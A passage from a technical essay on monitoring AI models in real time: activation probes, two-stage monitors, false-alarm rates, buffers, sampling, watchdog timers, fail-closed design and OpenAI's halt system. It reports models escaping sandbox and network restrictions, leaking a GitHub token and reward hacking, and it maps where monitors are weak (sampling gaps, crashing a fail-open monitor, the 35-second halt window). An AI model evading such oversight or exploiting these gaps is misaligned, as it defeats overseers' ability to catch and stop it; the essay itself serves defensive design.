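### A probe with a memory

Some of these problems may come from scoring each token or short passage separately. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at Reflection AI that keeps 128 numbers as a memory of the conversation and updates them at every token. The probe reads one layer of Beam, a model with 501 billion weights that uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe has about 350,000 weights, so it does roughly one multiplication for every 66,000 that the model does.

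The training data contained more than a million labelled passages from long sessions with AI agents. The company set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in one dataset. On a separate test set, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions and detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same passages as text, detected 72.7% with its threshold set the same way.

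The comparison favours the probe because its training and test labels came from the same process, in which language models answered a series of policy questions about each passage. Kimi K3 had a prompt based on the company's cyber policy, but only one attempt per passage. On isolated requests, unlike the long sessions in the training data, language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

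The results also depended on where the sessions came from. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 92% of harmful sessions from the company's simulated attacks but 73% of those from real use. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, it raised false alarms in 0.09% at this threshold and 0.56% at the looser one. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on the service's own traffic, since a rate from someone else's test could be wrong by a factor of ten.

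Alfano and colleagues also measured the probe's effect on speed. The system served Beam on four GPUs and held back each token until its score arrived. When the probe shared one of these GPUs, the service produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth GPU cut the loss in tokens per second to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. One extra GPU could probably run the probe for many copies of the model, though the test used only one copy.

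The 4.8% loss is thousands of times larger than the probe's share of the arithmetic. Most of it must come from scheduling, moving data and waiting for scores. A small monitor can therefore slow the model out of proportion to its size if the model has to wait for it.

### Behaviour that is harder to detect

Requests about weapons and hacking have a recognisable subject, which probably makes them easier for a probe to detect than other kinds of misconduct. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that look for mistakes in tool calls, the instructions that a model sends to other software. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the mistakes, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls on models with 70 billion weights, and 50% to 60% on models with about 8 billion. A monitor with that many false alarms would be useless for stopping calls, although it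 might help choose which ones to check.

Cheating is a more promising target. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on a task to get a higher score and describes probes that detect it in real time. This signal would be useful for monitoring AI agents during training, when there may be no harmful request for a text classifier to recognise.

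Probes also need more maintenance than text classifiers. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that an activation monitor depends on how one version of a model represents information. Further training can change this, so an operator has to retest the probe after every update and may have to retrain it. A fixed watchdog chip would need a secure way to replace the probe's weights.

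Real examples for training a probe are often scarce, and artificial ones may differ from real traffic. In a project to detect personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten, Goodfire found that probes trained on artificial data worked best on real data when a sparse autoencoder processed the activations first. A sparse autoencoder is another learned network, which translates activations into a longer list of features. Adding it improves accuracy but requires more computation.

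### Whether the monitor needs the original activations

The case for placing a monitor close to the model depends on the model's activations containing information that isn't available elsewhere. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* with four open models of 12 to 32 billion weights. The monitors had to predict whether a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a file had changed the model's answer.

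Some monitors were trained on the activations from the original conversation. Others got activations from a second run of the same model on a transcript that the researchers had paraphrased, put into a single message, or labeled as a replay. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

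Using the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. For one model, AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the conversation in a single message and 0.88 with a paraphrase. The monitors were more complex than a linear probe, so the result may not apply exactly to smaller monitors.

An operator could instead send only the text to a separate machine, which would run it through a copy of the model and apply a probe to the new activations. In the earlier example, this would need a connection of only 20 kilobytes per second. Software on the original machine couldn't falsify the new activations, although it could still falsify the text. But the monitor would need enough hardware to run the whole model, so it would no longer be small.

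A probe adds little protection if it mostly flags requests that the model would refuse anyway. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared probes with the model's own refusals at the same rate of false alarms. The linear probes caught between 25% and 48% of harmful cases. Their results ranged from 7 percentage points below the refusals to 10 points above.

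### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 10,000 of them.

Only 90 of about 10,090 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, if a share $p$ of requests is harmful, the monitor detects a share $d$ of them and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

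$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 111,000. None of the probes described above has shown a rate that low. The best probe that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged 0.03% of the harmless coding sessions at the stricter threshold. The language models flagged none of the 3,217 sessions, but that sample is far too small to demonstrate a rate of one in 111,000.

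Rarity also makes training harder, because there may be thousands of harmless examples for every harmful one. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes for spam and honesty. When they had very few positive examples, adding many negative ones generally worked better than using equal numbers of each. This is useful because harmless examples take almost no effort to collect.

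How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If every alarm blocks the user, 10,000 harmless people get no answer. If an alarm only starts a closer check, the operator runs 10,090 extra checks for 10 million requests, which adds little computation even if each check needs a fair amount.

### A second, stronger monitor

A two-stage monitor uses this difference. The first stage takes little compute, reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate second stage, which makes the decision. If the second stage also detected 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the first stage's, about 81 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. The share of alarms that were real would rise from 0.9% to 89%.

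That is the optimistic case, because a harmless chemistry question that triggers a probe may also trigger a language model. If the second stage cleared only 90% of the first stage's false alarms, 1,000 would remain and 7.5% of the final alarms would be real. The stages should therefore make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

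In the final system, the probe reads every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second model, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. This took about a fortieth of the computation needed for a language model to check everything. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

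A refusal rate of 0.05% is still high if harmful requests are very rare. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of these refusals would be justified. The true share could be higher, because the trial didn't establish how many requests were harmful.

Google's version uses the probe's decision when the score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that one such combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. These results had large uncertainty, so the saving is clearer than the improvement in accuracy.

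OpenAI uses more stages to monitor its AI agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

The first stage limits what such a system can catch, because the later stages never examine a case that the probe classifies as harmless. Operators can lower the probe's threshold to miss fewer cases, but the second stage then reads more traffic and soon accounts for most of the computation. If the second stage takes 8 billion operations per token and reads 5.5% of the traffic, it adds an average of 440 million operations per token, more than 1,000 times as many as the probe.

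The second stage is also a poor fit for idle cycles. It needs gigabytes of memory even when it has nothing to check, and suspicious requests are likely to be most common when the service has the least spare capacity. If the second stage shares a GPU with the main model, it can cause long delays, as the judge model in the *LOCAL* experiment did. An operator who wants decisions at peak load has to reserve accelerators for the second stage.

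## Recording, warning and stopping in time

Reserving accelerators for a monitor makes sense only if its results are needed quickly, which depends on whether the monitor's job is to keep a record, raise an alarm or halt the main computation. A monitor that only keeps records can run hours behind and still be useful, but one that guards payments has to finish checking each payment before it is sent.

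### How late each power can be

To keep a training log, the monitor has to copy the numbers before the accelerator overwrites them, and activations may last only milliseconds. There is almost no deadline for reading the log, which people may first open weeks later, when the model starts to behave strangely.

An alarm has to arrive while someone can still limit the damage. If a fault corrupts a training run, engineers go back to the last good copy of the weights and repeat the work done since. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each hour of delay in the alarm wastes about \$40,000. Cutting the delay to a minute saves nearly all of that, and cutting it further to a millisecond saves less than \$700 more.

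A streamed answer, which the user reads while the model is still writing, leaves much less time. At 50 tokens per second, a check that takes one second lets about 50 tokens through before it can stop the rest. Showing that much may be acceptable if the full answer is ten pages of dangerous instructions, but it is more than enough to reveal a password. The service can prevent this by showing all text one second late. The user waits an extra second at the start, and then the text appears at its normal speed.

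A check on an agent's irreversible action has to finish before the action starts, because there is no time to stop it afterward. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub token, a key to an account, in a public repository. The owner can cancel a leaked token, but nobody can recall every copy of a published private document.

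Agents act far less often than they produce tokens. If an agent takes one outside action a minute and each check takes two seconds, the checks slow it by about 3%. A two-second pause after every token would make the same agent about 100 times slower.

### When records arrive too fast

A monitor that falls behind needs a buffer, a piece of memory that holds records until it can process them. If records arrive at $a$ bytes per second and the monitor processes $s$ bytes per second, with $a$ greater than $s$, an empty buffer of $B$ bytes fills after

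$$t = \frac{B}{a-s}$$

With 1.0 gigabyte per second coming in and 0.9 going out, a 2-gigabyte buffer fills in 20 seconds. A buffer ten times as large takes 200 seconds to fill, but it delays the verdicts. A record at the end of a full 2-gigabyte buffer waits 2.2 seconds, compared with 22 seconds in the larger one.

Buffers absorb short bursts well. If the same overload lasts ten seconds and the input then drops to 0.5 gigabytes per second, the monitor catches up in 2.5 seconds and loses nothing.

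A monitor that runs on leftover cycles slows down just as its work increases. In the tests by Balmau and colleagues, the heaviest load was about four times the lightest and left at most a third as much spare capacity. A monitor that checks every token would therefore have had at most a twelfth as much capacity per token. A simple probe would still fit easily into the remaining capacity if it could get its data in time, but a text classifier might not. A busy period can last for hours.

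The designer has to choose whether the system loses part of the record or slows the model down when an overload continues after the buffer is full.

| Choice | Result in the 1.0 and 0.9 example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop records when the buffer is full | 10% of the data is lost | An attacker can cause the gaps by sending heavy traffic |
| Check a random sample | 10% of the data goes unchecked | The monitor can miss events that happen only once |
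| Stall the main computation | The model's work takes 11% longer | The slowdown comes at the busiest time |
| Reserve capacity | The monitor needs to be 11% faster | The extra capacity costs money in quiet periods too |

Khatri's library drops records by default, while the CDC 6600's stunt box stalled the central processor to admit a waiting peripheral request. A monitor that drops records should at least count the ones it drops. The count takes a few bytes and lets an investigator tell a quiet period from a gap in the log.

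### What sampling misses

Suppose the monitor checks each record with probability $q$, chosen independently, and a problem appears in $k$ records. The chance that it misses all of them is

$$(1-q)^k$$

With a 1% sample, the monitor has a 99% chance of missing a problem that appears once and a 37% chance of missing one that appears 100times. The chance of a miss falls below 5% only when the problem appears at least 299 times. These figures assume that the monitor recognises the problem in every affected record it checks. If it recognises the problem in only a share $d$ of them, the effective sampling rate falls from $q$ to $qd$.

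Sampling works quite well for detecting faulty hardware. Every fault that AEGIS detected in ByteDance's training jobs recurred on the same GPU, so a check that missed a fault once could catch it later. Sampling is very bad at catching an agent that publishes a secret file only once, because the event doesn't recur.

The choice of what to sample can matter more than the sampling rate. A monitor that can check only 10% of all tokens will miss a harmful passage of 50 tokens 90% of the time if it samples whole conversations at random, but only 0.5% of the time if it samples individual tokens at random. Sampling individual tokens works only if one token is enough to recognise the problem. That is plausible for a probe, because a token's activations also carry information about the text before it, but a text classifier needs the whole passage.

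The choice also has to be unpredictable, or someone could put all the bad records where the monitor won't look.

### Log-based architectures

Computer engineers faced the same problem with ordinary programs. Software tools that check every instruction typically slow a program by a factor of 10 to 100, so developers used them to find bugs but not in daily operation. In 2006, *Log-based architectures for general-purpose monitoring of deployed code* proposed running the checks on another core, one of the several processors on a modern chip. In *Flexible Hardware Acceleration for Instruction-Grain Program Monitoring* (2008), Chen, Kozuch and colleagues developed a faster version and tested it in simulation.

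1. When the main program finishes an instruction on one core, the hardware writes a record of its type and of the registers and memory addresses it used. Compression shrinks the record to less than a byte.
2. The record goes into a log buffer of 64 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, in a cache that both cores share.
3. The other core reads the records in order and runs a short routine for each kind of event. One monitor, for example, keeps a bit for every byte of the program's memory and uses it to check that the program has reserved the memory it is accessing.

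When the log is full, the main program stalls until there is room. Chen and colleagues accepted this slowdown to keep the record complete.

The buffer hardly helps against a steady overload. A 64-kilobyte log holds about 65,000 records. If the main core finished a billion instructions per second and the monitor handled a third as many, the log would fill in about a tenth of a millisecond, and the program would then run at the monitor's pace. Only faster checking can prevent this slowdown, so Chen and colleagues added hardware to reduce the monitor's work.

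| What the monitor looks for | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|
| Use of memory that the program hasn't reserved | 3.23 | 1.02 |
| Dangerous use of untrusted input | 3.36 | 1.36 |
| The same, with a history of where the input went | 4.21 | 1.51 |
| Conflicting use of data by parallel threads | 4.25 | 1.40 |
| Use of unreserved memory or of values never set | 7.80 | 3.27 |

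The times are averages, relative to the same program without a monitor. Most of the test programs did a lot of arithmetic, so the monitor had trouble keeping up. The only memory-bound program barely slowed down. That is encouraging for decode, although the monitor in these tests ran on its own core.

Some of the improvement came from skipping repeated checks. For instance, once the monitor has approved an address, it needn't check that address again until the program releases or reserves memory. Similarly, if thousands of requests share a long set of instructions, an AI monitor could check the instructions once and reuse the result, but it couldn't do this for newly written text.

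Another shortcut reduced coverage. When a program combined two values, the monitor for untrusted input treated the result as safe. Chen and colleagues argued that real attacks of this kind almost always copy their input directly, but acknowledged that an attacker might deliberately exploit the rule.

Because the monitor worked from a log, it also noticed an error only after it had happened. To contain the damage, the main program had to wait at every system call (a request to the operating system, for example to write a file) until the monitor had checked everything in the log. A faulty program could therefore ruin its own data before the monitor noticed, but not the operating system or other programs.

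This rule would suit AI agents well. The agent could write and reason without waiting, and the service would hold each outside action until the monitor had caught up. With the 2-gigabyte buffer in the earlier example, the wait would be at most 2.2 seconds. The monitor would still have to keep up on average.

### Blocking checks and later checks

AI companies use both checks that hold back output or actions and checks that run afterwards. The probe at Reflection AI, for example, held back every token until its score arrived. OpenAI also blocks actions. Its employees normally have to use a feature called Auto-Review with the coding agent Codex, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Auto-Review assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user.

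OpenAI's multi-stage monitoring of models in training and testing is much slower. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they should pause the work. An agent producing 50 tokens per second could write 180,000 tokens in that hour.

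OpenAI estimated that the system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Nearly all of this must come from the stages after the probes. A check that runs later can use idle hardware more easily than one that delays an answer, but a monitor that uses 20% is no longer a small program that runs on idle cycles.

Waiting gives a check more evidence. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then uploaded its work to GitHub. Many such steps may look harmless on their own. After a model's public release, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's investigators can also combine information from several accounts, which a check on a single answer can't do.

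An incident on 20 September 2026 shows that a fast alarm does little good if the shutdown fails. A research model at OpenAI got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. Detection took less than a tenth of the total time, so a faster probe would have made little difference.

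### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is much simpler than any of these monitors. It is a counter that counts down to zero unless the program it protects regularly resets it. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer or puts it into a safe state. The timer needs no information about what the program is calculating.

A watchdog timer's weakness is that a broken program may keep resetting it. Engineers can reduce this risk by resetting the timer only after some progress, such as a completed training step, rather than in a separate loop that might keep running after everything else has stopped. Some timers also react if the reset comes too early, which can reveal a program stuck in a short loop. None of this helps against a model that misbehaves while all its software runs normally.

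A timer is probably more useful for watching the monitor. The monitor sends a heartbeat, say once a second, and a timer outside it responds if the heartbeats stop. Choosing how long to wait is difficult. If the network loses one heartbeat in 1,000 and a single loss triggers the timer, there will be about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for three losses in a row reduces this to about one in 32 years, but means a three-second delay. With 10,000 monitors, there would still be a false alarm roughly every 28 hours. Lost heartbeats also tend to come in groups, because a busy network drops many messages at once, so the real rate would be higher.

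### When the monitor goes silent

Someone has to decide in advance what happens when the timer runs out. Engineers call a system fail-open if it continues without its monitor and fail-closed if it stops.

A fail-open system loses no computing time, but it runs unprotected until someone repairs the monitor. That gives an attacker, or a misbehaving agent, a reason to crash the monitor first. If the system is fail-closed, crashing the monitor gains the agent nothing, but an outsider who only wants to disrupt the service can do so by attacking the monitor.

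Accidental failures are the bigger drawback of failing closed, especially in training. Suppose each of 10,000 accelerators has its own monitor, each monitor is down 0.01% of the time (about nine seconds a day), and the failures are independent. If one failed monitor stops the whole job, the job will be stopped about 63% of the time. With two monitors per accelerator, either of which is enough, that falls to 0.01%. But a programming error shared by both monitors would still stop the job.

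A grace period can also avoid needless stops. The system keeps running while the monitor is down, and the buffer stores records for the monitor to check when it returns. How long this can last depends on what the monitor reads. At the rates in the earlier example, with 5,000 tokens per second, 2 gigabytes can hold about 28 hours of text but only 24 seconds of activations from one layer. The record stays complete during that time, but the monitor can't warn anyone.

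The sensible response to a monitor outage depends on the monitor's role. If the monitor only keeps a log, stopping an expensive training run over a short outage would be hard to justify. If it approves an agent's actions, the service should probably fail closed, refusing those actions until the monitor is back, but it can still let the model answer ordinary questions.

### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI has chosen to fail closed for research on its most capable models. *Control Room*, which OpenAI published on 9 November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI repeated this figure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its wider account of how it handles models from training to release.

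The mechanism is fairly simple, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains:

1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. The next time that job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If the job is on the stop list, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. By November, the covered jobs included all research jobs on frontier models. OpenAI's public services have separate emergency arrangements.

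Researchers' own programs don't need a working stop function, because the refusal happens in the shared software that runs the model. The CDC 6600's exchange jump could also interrupt a program without its cooperation, though it took only microseconds. The arrangement would have been useful in September if the halt order had reached the shared software. Someone who could alter the software that checks permissions might still get around it.

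A halt that takes 35 seconds is fast enough to end a long attempt to break out of a sandbox, but too slow to stop an agent from sending a file, which takes less than a second. In 35 seconds, one agent running at 50 tokens per second can write up to 1,750 tokens. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, and a group of that size could write 17.5 million. The 35 seconds are counted from the halt order, so they don't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do.

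Refusing further output also doesn't by itself stop an ordinary program that the agent has already started. A script that is copying data to another computer could continue after the model's output has stopped. To stop the copying, the operator has to shut down the machine running the script or cut its network connection.
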